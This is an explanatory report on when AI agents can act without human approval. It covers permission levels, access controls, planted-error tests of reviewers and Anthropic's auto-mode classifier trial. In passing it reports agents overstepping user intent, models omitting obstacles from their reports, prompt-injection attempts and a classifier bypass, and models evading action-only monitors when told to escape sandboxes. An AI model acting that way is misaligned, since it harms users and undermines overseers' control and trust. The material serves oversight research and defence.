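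The test for manipulation is easy to leave out. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its own IT requests. Dayos asked how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer later audits some of these. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. None of the three questions covers manipulation, such as an impostor asking for a password reset.

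### Four tasks compared

Applying the tests to four tasks gives something like this:

| Task | Can someone undo it? | Can someone check it cheaply? | How soon does an error show? | Who bears it? | Can outsiders manipulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a report | Yes, by going back to the original | Yes, a program can compare the words and figures | When someone opens it | Staff | Hardly, if staff wrote the report |
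| Refunding $20 | Partly, the retailer can ask for the money back | The order and amount, but not the customer's story | In days if the agent refuses wrongly, perhaps never if it overpays | The retailer, or the customer after a wrong refusal | Yes, the customer writes the request |
| Changing a live database | Only with a working backup, and before anyone uses the wrong data | The format, but often not whether the values are true | At once or after months | Everyone who relies on the data | Sometimes, through incoming data |
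| Filing a court document | No, a correction doesn't erase the original | The citations, but not the quality of the argument | Often weeks later, when the other side or the judge responds | The client | Yes, through the other side's documents |

Adding these into a total would be a mistake, because a good result on one test can't make up for a disastrous one on another. Hsu and colleagues likewise treat a failed safety requirement as disqualifying, however good the agent's average test result is.

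Formatting the report should be released first because it is the only task that does well on all five tests. It may not need an agent. IMDA points out that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better, and an ordinary template might be enough for this one. Releasing it is still an easy way for an organisation to practise removing a check.

The case for releasing refunds second is less clear. Under Ghanem's rule, an action can run without supervision if it is easy to reverse, low in consequence, easy to verify independently and hard to manipulate. An action that fails only one of these conditions can still run within preset limits if someone can halt it and audits a sample afterwards. The refund fails more than one and can wait for a clerk, so on a strict reading the clerk should keep approving each payment. But Ghanem values reversibility because it turns an error into a cost, and a wrong $20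 refund is already only a cost. A retailer that limits the agent to 100 such refunds a day can lose at most $2,000 a day, and can compare that loss with the cost of the clerk's time. This reasoning covers only overpayment, so the agent could pay refunds without approval but pass every refusal to the clerk.

For the database, the agent can start by working on a copy while a person approves each change to the live version. It might later make small changes to the live version alone, once the organisation has tested an automatic way to reverse them. The court filing comes last. An agent can draft it, but a lawyer should read and file it.

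### Capability and permission

A better model would change few entries in that table. It would make fewer mistakes, but a court filing would be just as hard to take back. This is the main reason to rate an agent's capability separately from what it is permitted to do, as Zheng and colleagues do at ExxonMobil. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs someone to sign off.

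Reviewers first rate what the system can do, from C1 (recognising patterns) to C5 (running an entire operation). They then choose one of five permission levels, A1 to A5, by considering the possible impact, reversibility, accountability and safeguards. The capability rating sets the highest level they can choose. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

One of ExxonMobil's systems repairs gaps in the sensor data from drilling. When a user asks it to find and fix gaps, a supervising agent sends the work to specialised agents. One finds the gaps, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and another starts a "backfill" job to supply the missing data. Each specialised agent rates only C3, but together they plan and complete a goal in several steps, so the system rates C4. It could technically run at A4, but ExxonMobil keeps it at A3, where a person monitors the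 results, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them.

The system has a lot in its favour. People can check its output against independent data, each specialised agent reasons in only three or four steps, and Zheng and colleagues describe the repairs as reversible. It falls short of A4 for two reasons:

- At A4 nobody would approve individual steps, and a bad backfill job can corrupt other systems that use the data, silently lower its quality or waste computing power.
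- ExxonMobil isn't prepared to delegate open-ended work on a data platform that is critical to production, whatever the agent's technical ability.

Although the first reason seems to conflict with the claim that repairs are reversible, both can hold if an error can go unnoticed. Engineers can rerun a bad job, but they can't undo decisions that people have already based on its data. The second reason is harder to assess because Zheng and colleagues give no error rate or test result that would persuade ExxonMobil to move the agent beyond A3. Without one, the agent could stay at A3 however well it performs, or move up because people have become impatient.

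ExxonMobil gives even less permission to a system that helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but may only advise (A2). Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

Luo and colleagues put capability, autonomy and responsibility on a single six-level scale. This makes products easier to compare, but the scale can't represent ExxonMobil's decision to hold a capable system back. Rating capability and autonomy separately solves that problem. However, using capability as a ceiling on autonomy can restrict a simple system that would be safe to leave alone because its domain is narrow. Zheng and colleagues allow a pattern-recognition model no more than A1, where a person calls it for each task. Hsu and colleagues place card-fraud systems in their highest tier of autonomy,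 though these may do little more than recognise patterns. The systems approve or decline payments in milliseconds under preset rules.

### Enforcing the limits

Instructing an agent to limit refunds to $20 doesn't guarantee that it will. IMDA recommends using access controls rather than instructions wherever possible, because an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, even if it disregards its instructions.

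Restricted credentials are the most basic of these controls. The agent gets its own login, with access only to what the task requires and preferably for a limited time. IMDA adds that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cybersecurity agencies from five countries, illustrates the danger of broad access with a scenario in which an agent that installs software updates can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence. If its login had only allowed it to install patches, the deletion would have failed however the agent understood the request.

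Spending caps need to limit more than the size of each payment. Hsu and colleagues list caps by value, volume and velocity (how quickly transactions follow one another). A $20 limit on each refund wouldn't stop an agent from paying 10,000 refunds overnight.

Lists of excluded cases mark where the task ends. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a coding agent is allowed to read code, run tests and propose a change, but not to merge or release the change, alter access controls, or read passwords and other secrets. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of prohibited ones alone, because it also blocks actions nobody thought to prohibit.

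People can try these limits in a test environment before any real money or data is at stake. The agent needs separate logins for the test and live systems, or a mistake in the test could reach real customers. IMDA advises testers to attempt forbidden actions and confirm that they fail. Cuneo and colleagues suggest more specific tests for a fictional bank's payment assistant. If someone changes the payee after the customer has approved a payment, the bank's system must reject it. If the connection drops after a payment has gone through, the system must check what happened before it pays again.

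### Limits the agent cannot change

All these controls are useless if the agent can rewrite them. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) formalizes this principle for agents that run computer systems. At each step, the agent may take only actions that are allowed without a new human decision. New evidence can make the agent more certain, but it cannot loosen those permissions. If the refund agent becomes sure that a customer deserves $25, it still has to ask a person for approval.

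In practice, the agent must not be able to:

- change its own permissions or spending caps
- edit or delete the log of its actions
- switch off a control or go around an approval
- pass its powers to another agent without authorisation.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends most of these restrictions. For approvals, Cuneo and colleagues have the payment service check that the customer approved the exact payee and amount, and give the agent no login that bypasses this check. The ban on delegating powers matters because agents can do together what none could do alone. For example, Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, a second that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it.

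Ghanem also reserves some decisions for people at every level of autonomy. These include changing what the system is supposed to do, widening its limits, replacing its model and accepting whatever risk remains.

### How a narrow domain widens

People can still widen the domain themselves, a little at a time. A manager might raise the refund limit to $30 for Christmas and forget to lower it. In January somebody adds electronics, because the agent has done well with kettles, and in March the support team connects the agent to live chat. Each change looks small, and nobody compares the result with the task the retailer originally assessed. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more. A domain can also widen without anyone deciding it should, for example when a supplier updates the model or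 adds a tool.

The main safeguard is to treat every exception as a new decision. Ghanem wants each widening of the limits recorded with the name of the person who made it. At Cuneo and colleagues' fictional bank, a new source of bills stays outside the domain until it passes checks for privacy, quality and hidden instructions, even though the payment process hasn't changed. Approvals for Hsu and colleagues' example agents expire after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. *HAIF* adds a register of everything the team has delegated, with the reasons and results, and recommends handing work back to a person so routinely that nobody sees it as a failure.

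None of these proposals comes with evidence that it stops domains from widening. A register wouldn't stop a manager from approving a hundred small exceptions one by one. The retailer should therefore repeat the five tests on the whole domain each time it adds something, as well as on the addition itself. A $30 limit, electronics and live chat may each seem harmless, but together they give fraudsters larger refunds on goods that are easy to resell, and a quick way to find out which stories get a refund.

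## Testing the human check against an automatic one

Even with limits on what the refund agent may do, the retailer still has a clerk who approves each payment. Whether to keep that approval depends on its catch rate, the share of harmful actions or wrong outputs that a check stops. The retailer can measure this rate by planting errors and counting how many the clerk stops. The approval log isn't enough, because a clerk who approves 99 refunds in 100 may be supervising a very good agent or may have stopped reading the requests.

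Anthropic published a large test of this kind in August 2026, when it made an automatic check the default in Claude Code. Paid testers stopped 14% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check stopped 89%. This is strong evidence against having a person click through one command after another, but much weaker evidence against other kinds of human check.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

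People miss an agent's errors partly because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that audit software, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a clerk pays $800 for an $80 kettle because the agent proposed it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system didn't flag, such as a second claim for the same kettle.

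Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

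Training in AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, against 91% in the other group. If they matched the other group on the three cases without errors, they got only about 62% of the other three right.

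Approval fatigue is different because it doesn't require trust in the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for when people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. A clerk who distrusts the agent may still approve the 200th request of the day without checking it carefully. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

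Some prompts would defeat even an alert reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to the user's review. In 80 of them, users had let every action through without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. (A few involved both.)

Fatigue is hard to prove from approval records. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also left fewer comments on the code, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. This looks like habituation, but the agents may also have improved, which would justify approving more of their work. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule that out because they had no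 measure of the code's quality. Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows which cases are wrong.

### How to plant errors

Other industries already test their staff this way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out that the US agency responsible for airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results somebody else already knows. For the refund agent, a test could go like this:

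1. List the errors that matter, starting with ones that have already happened. These might be a wrong amount, a wrong customer, a duplicate claim and an unjustified refusal.
2. Write realistic examples of each, including some in which information is missing.
3. Slip them into the clerk's normal queue at different times of day, and make sure that approving one moves no money.
4. Tell the clerks that tests take place, but not when or what kind of error to expect.
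5. Count the planted errors they stop, and also the sound refunds they stop. A clerk who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%.
6. Run the same cases through any automatic check under consideration, and record which cases each check caught.

Planted errors should be rare, because if one refund in five is wrong, clerks will soon notice and look harder than they normally would. A retailer that handles 200 refunds a day could plant two a day and have 50 results after five working weeks. Fifty results are enough to tell a good check from a useless one, but they give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If clerks stop 40 of the 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%.

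The second step mentions missing information because checkers find it hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake.

Even a careful test probably overstates how well the human check works. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones, which is the problem Ghanem's ratio measures.

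Asking reviewers how confident they are is no substitute for testing whether they catch defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

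Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though each of those groups had only six or seven people.

### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest. They worked in a test environment with Claude Code, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic then had its automatic check assess the same commands, using a classifier model that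 labels each action "allow" or "block".

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester let it through | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89.0%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

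In this trial, a retailer would have gained almost nothing by keeping the person as well as the classifier. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. Together, the two checks stopped 943 commands, which raises the catch rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%.

The main reason is that the testers caught so little of anything. But their misses also overlapped with the classifier's. If the two had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16, and chance would rarely reduce that to 6. Presumably some commands looked harmless to both. The share that gets past two checks is therefore:

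share missed by both = (share the first check misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

Here that is 11.0% × 94.8%, or 10.4%. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give 9.5%, which is slightly too optimistic. Assuming independence causes only a small error here because the testers missed most commands. The error can be large when both checks are good.

Other pairings can add much more. In Litvak's test, the best AI system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the other systems caught 22 of the 29 it missed. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when several systems review the same work. Still, a retailer with money for one more check should compare a second automatic check with a person clicking "approve".

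Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts for single commands but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The contrast suggests that people engage much more with a decision about what the agent should do than with repeated requests to run commands. Neither rate measures how well users catch mistakes, because someone may reject a sound plan if they prefer another approach, and most single commands deserve approval.

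### How the automatic check works

Anthropic calls the arrangement "auto mode". The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. As Anthropic described the design in March 2026, an action passes through up to four stages:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
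2. Most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages or changing files elsewhere, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt.
3. If the first stage blocks an action, a second stage reasons through the case step by step and makes the final decision.
4. If the second stage also blocks it, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

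After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no user to ask, it stops. The user therefore reviews the hardest sessions, but without having spent the last hour approving routine commands.

The classifier is a language model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, since a web page or file might contain instructions from an attacker. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take over the agent. Without the explanations and results, the classifier lacks some facts. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier may be unable to tell whose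 job it is.

The two-stage design causes fewer interruptions but misses more dangerous actions. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at Anthropic, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

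In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### Clear dangers and unclear permission

The planted commands in Anthropic's trial were clearly dangerous. Agents also do harm with ordinary-looking commands that affect something the user never meant the agent to touch. Automatic checks are much worse at stopping these commands.

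Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks that were deliberately vague about which files, jobs or services the agent could change. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that edits to project files never reach the classifier, and these made up 37% of all actions that changed something. Even among the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70% of those that went too far. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

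Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the tasks with newer versions of three coding agents. The automatic check in Claude Code approved 13 of 24 unauthorized actions (54%), the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35 (80%), and the one in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 (93%). The checks also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, so on this evidence they barely distinguished permitted actions from unauthorized ones.

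The checks often lacked the information needed to recognize that an action went too far. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. A human reviewer would have missed them too, unless they already knew the relevant facts, such as who owned the files.

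When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change, the checks' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checks blocked only 2% or 3% of permitted actions. Switching to a stronger model did not bring a similar improvement. The agents also behaved better with the added sentence, and none proposed an action outside the limits in 384 new runs. A retailer should therefore put the refund agent's limits where both the agent and the automatic check can read them.

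Even with the rules stated, Codex's check in one run approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. That may be reasonable for changing a scratch file but not for exceeding a spending limit, which is another reason to enforce such limits through access controls.

People can also do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject each action stopped about 60% of these, and an automatic reviewer stopped about 54%, a difference small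 enough to be due to chance.

The task was easier than clicking through commands in Claude Code because there were only 18 prompts, they described each action in plain language, and participants had just practised on examples. A refund clerk's work is more like this task than like approving a programmer's commands, so the retailer has good reason to run its own test.

A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance and stopped only about 40%. They mostly chose "ask me" as the rule, then approved the agent's requests.

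### How much weight the trial can bear

Anthropic designed the trial, sells the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It says that teams and companies that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic's interest in the result is a good reason for someone independent to repeat the trial, although a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for small choices in the design to explain.

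A bigger problem is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had no data to lose and no colleagues to answer to, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a developer whose company's database is at stake. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The trial gives a good estimate of how well people check commands when mistakes have no consequences for them, but only a rough idea of how well they would do it in their own work.

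Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that every tester would catch about one dangerous command in seven, or that one tester in seven is careful and the rest aren't. An employer would want to know which, because in the second case it would be worth finding the careful reviewers. Anthropic didn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped safe commands in the trial.

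Evidence from real use partly fills the gap. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

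The developers were doing real work, but Anthropic didn't randomly assign them to either mode. They may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, which would put more harm in those sessions however good the check was. "Manual" is also a loose description, because by June about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged, so 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for auto mode can't be read as the risk of an ordinary session. If the systems had flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 in auto mode, serious harm would have occurred in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 automatic ones, which would reverse the ranking. Nothing suggests that the real flagging rates look like this.

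The classifier was also tested against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it read, and none of its 720 attempts worked on any of three Claude models in auto mode. Little of this result was due to the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no permission check. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a security researcher got past the classifier later in August.

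The evidence supports Anthropic's decision for developers who were already approving prompts with little attention. It doesn't show that the classifier is better than an attentive reviewer who knows the project. Anthropic itself wrote in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

### What an automatic check can't see

A permission check determines whether an agent may do something, not whether it has done the job well. Adobe and Nuro, two of the companies that Anthropic names as users of auto mode, no longer have people approve each action, but their engineers still review the finished code.

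That review depends partly on what the agent reports. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than an earlier model did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. A permission check wouldn't catch an omission, because it can only block actions. If the refund agent couldn't open the returns policy and guessed, the payment would look like any other, but a log of the documents it opened would show that the policy wasn't among them.

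Another way to supervise an agent is to read the reasoning it writes down as it works. Anthropic regards this as a complement to its classifier, which is given only the agent's actions and so can't detect a bad intention behind a harmless-looking command. But this is becoming less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

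The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed-off test environments. Recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. This matters for Claude Code because its classifier doesn't see the model's reasoning either. Since the models were told to escape, the result shows what they can do, not how often they would try it. A catch rate measured on one model may not hold for the next, so a company should repeat its planted-error test whenever it changes the model.

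### Where a person should still review

Anthropic still recommends human review when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. This makes sense, even though people caught so little in the trial, if reviewing a few important changes is a different job from the one the testers did.

Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful changes a year to a retailer's live database. A classifier that stops 89% of them lets through about one a year. A reviewer who catches 5% of the rest, as Anthropic's testers did, hardly changes that. A reviewer who catches 60%, roughly the rate in Yan's study, reduces the number to fewer than one every two years. If the whole business relies on the database, the extra mistakes caught could easily have cost more than the reviewer's wages, but they wouldn't if each were only a $20 refund.

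Reaching 60% depends partly on asking people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards for a coding agent, one that asks a person for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The second nominally provides more oversight, but by the 300th routine request the person may approve a malicious action without reading it. An automatic check that handles routine cases first can therefore improve the human check.

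Fewer prompts won't be enough, because the testers did badly even at the start of a session. The reviewer also needs time, knowledge of the system and a description of what the action will do. A useful request to change the database would include the command, the number of customer records it affects and whether a working backup exists. Asking for a decision when people tend to engage, such as when the agent presents its plan, also helps.

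Evidence supports some aids to human checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors used ChatGPT's advice on six cases, three with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation based on the judgement of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A clerk could likewise work out the refund before seeing the agent's figure, at least for large amounts.

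*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and became more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that tested only for speed and satisfaction would have adopted the interface without learning that it did little for accuracy.

The people who remain as the last check need testing as much as the ones a company plans to remove. Pistillo and colleagues found that AI companies have had outsiders plant faults to test their automatic monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. The retailer can avoid this gap by also planting a few wrong refunds above $500, where the clerk's approval is the last check before the money goes out.

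## How much supervised experience is enough

The clerk who approves the agent's payments has found no errors in 250 refunds. These results are the agent's supervised record, meaning its results from when people were still checking its work. How much the retailer can learn from this record depends on the number of cases and the share of errors the clerk catches, and even a long record may be a poor guide to next year's refunds.

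### The rule of three

A clean record can't prove that an agent never fails. It can make a high failure rate implausible, because an agent that failed often would almost certainly have done so by now. The calculation goes like this:

1. If the agent fails in a share p of cases, it gets any one case right with probability 1 − p.
2. If the cases are independent, it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
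3. Find the p at which such a clean run has only a 5% chance: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
5. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent has no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 250 cases, the bound is 1.2%. An agent that fails in 1.2% of cases would still get through 250 without a failure about one time in 20. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

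Whether a 1.2% error rate is good enough depends on how much harm the errors do. If the retailer handles 200 refunds of $20 each day, errors at that rate would cost it about $48 a day, probably less than the clerk's wages. Utah also uses a threshold of 250 cases for its prescription-renewal agent, where a 1.2% error rate over 100,000 renewals would mean errors for 1,200 patients.

The bound is the worst plausible rate, and the true rate may be much lower. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the target of 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of passing the test by getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. A retailer can allow for this by accepting a few failures in a longer record. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the retailer would need about 4,700 cases to show a rate below 0.1%. Two failures raise it to about 6.3.

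The retailer must not simply restart the count after each failure and wait for a clean run. An agent that gets 1.2% of refunds wrong will take about 1,600 cases on average, or eight days' work, to get 250 right in a row. The retailer can restart the count only if someone has fixed the cause of the failure. Otherwise it must count every case, including those before the clean run.

### Allowing for errors the reviewer missed

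So far the calculation assumes that the clerk notices every failure. If the clerk notices only a share c, failures come to light in a share p × c of cases, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × c)

In effect, a low catch rate shortens the record. If the clerk catches 60% of errors, 250 clean cases are worth only 150.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Upper bound after 250 clean cases | Clean cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Working days at 200 cases a day |
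|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 3,000 | 15 |
| 60% | 2.0% | 5,000 | 25 |
| 13.6% | 8.8% | about 22,000 | 110 |

The last row uses the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's trial to illustrate how little 250 clean cases would prove if the reviewer missed errors as often as they did. Those testers were approving programming commands, while Utah's threshold concerns prescriptions, and a doctor may catch far more errors.

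The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to catch. If the clerk can't recognise a kind of error, such as a convincing false story about a broken kettle, then c is zero for that kind and no number of clean cases puts a limit on its rate. The retailer should calculate a separate bound for each serious type of error, using the catch rate for planted errors of that type. It should also use the low end of the range for that rate, such as 67% for clerks who stopped 40 of 50, which gives a bound of 1.8% after 250 cases.

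A low catch rate is also an argument for removing the clerk. If the clerk stops only 13.6% of the agent's errors, the other 86.4% already reach customers, so ending the review would add little harm. The low rate also means the retailer knows less about the agent, but it can learn more from complaints and returned payments. If these reveal half of the errors that the clerk misses, the combined catch rate rises to 57% and the bound falls from 8.8% to 2.1%. Complaints take time to arrive, though, so the retailer shouldn't count last week's refunds yet.

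### RAND's calculation for driving

The same equation shows why the makers of self-driving cars had trouble proving their cars safe. In a 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

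That was the easy case, because it assumed that nobody would die. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for cars that do sometimes crash:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
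| A rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

To estimate a rate to within 20%, a company has to observe about 96 events. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. The mileage in the last row is also enough to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take far more driving to establish, and showing that the cars had only 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

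Waymo's 271 million driverless miles almost exactly match the distance given for deaths in the first row, but that distance applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths.

Companies got around the problem in two ways. One was simulation, which Kalra and Paddock had recommended along with scenario tests and pilot studies. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation. The other was to count less severe crashes, as Waymo did when it compared its cars with human drivers. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company needs to drive only about one-seventieth as far to measure the injury rate.

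A company can learn about deaths by counting injuries only if the two have the same causes. In driving they often do, since braking late can bruise someone at 15 miles an hour and kill someone at 50. A retailer can use the same reasoning for some errors. If the agent looks up the wrong customer, it might misdirect $20 or $500, so a low rate of small misdirected payments is some evidence that large ones are rare too. But fewer arithmetic mistakes are no evidence that the agent can resist a fraudster.

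### Why a clean record may not carry over

Even a long record can make an agent look better than it is if people corrected its work without recording it. A clerk who sees $800 on a claim for an $80 kettle may correct the figure and approve the payment, and the log will show only an approved refund. Colleagues may also reword a confusing request before the agent gets it, or handle the awkward ones themselves. Car companies face a similar problem when a safety driver takes over, and they later analyse whether the car would have crashed without the driver. The retailer can do a similar analysis if it saves the agent's original answer and treats every correction as a possible failure.

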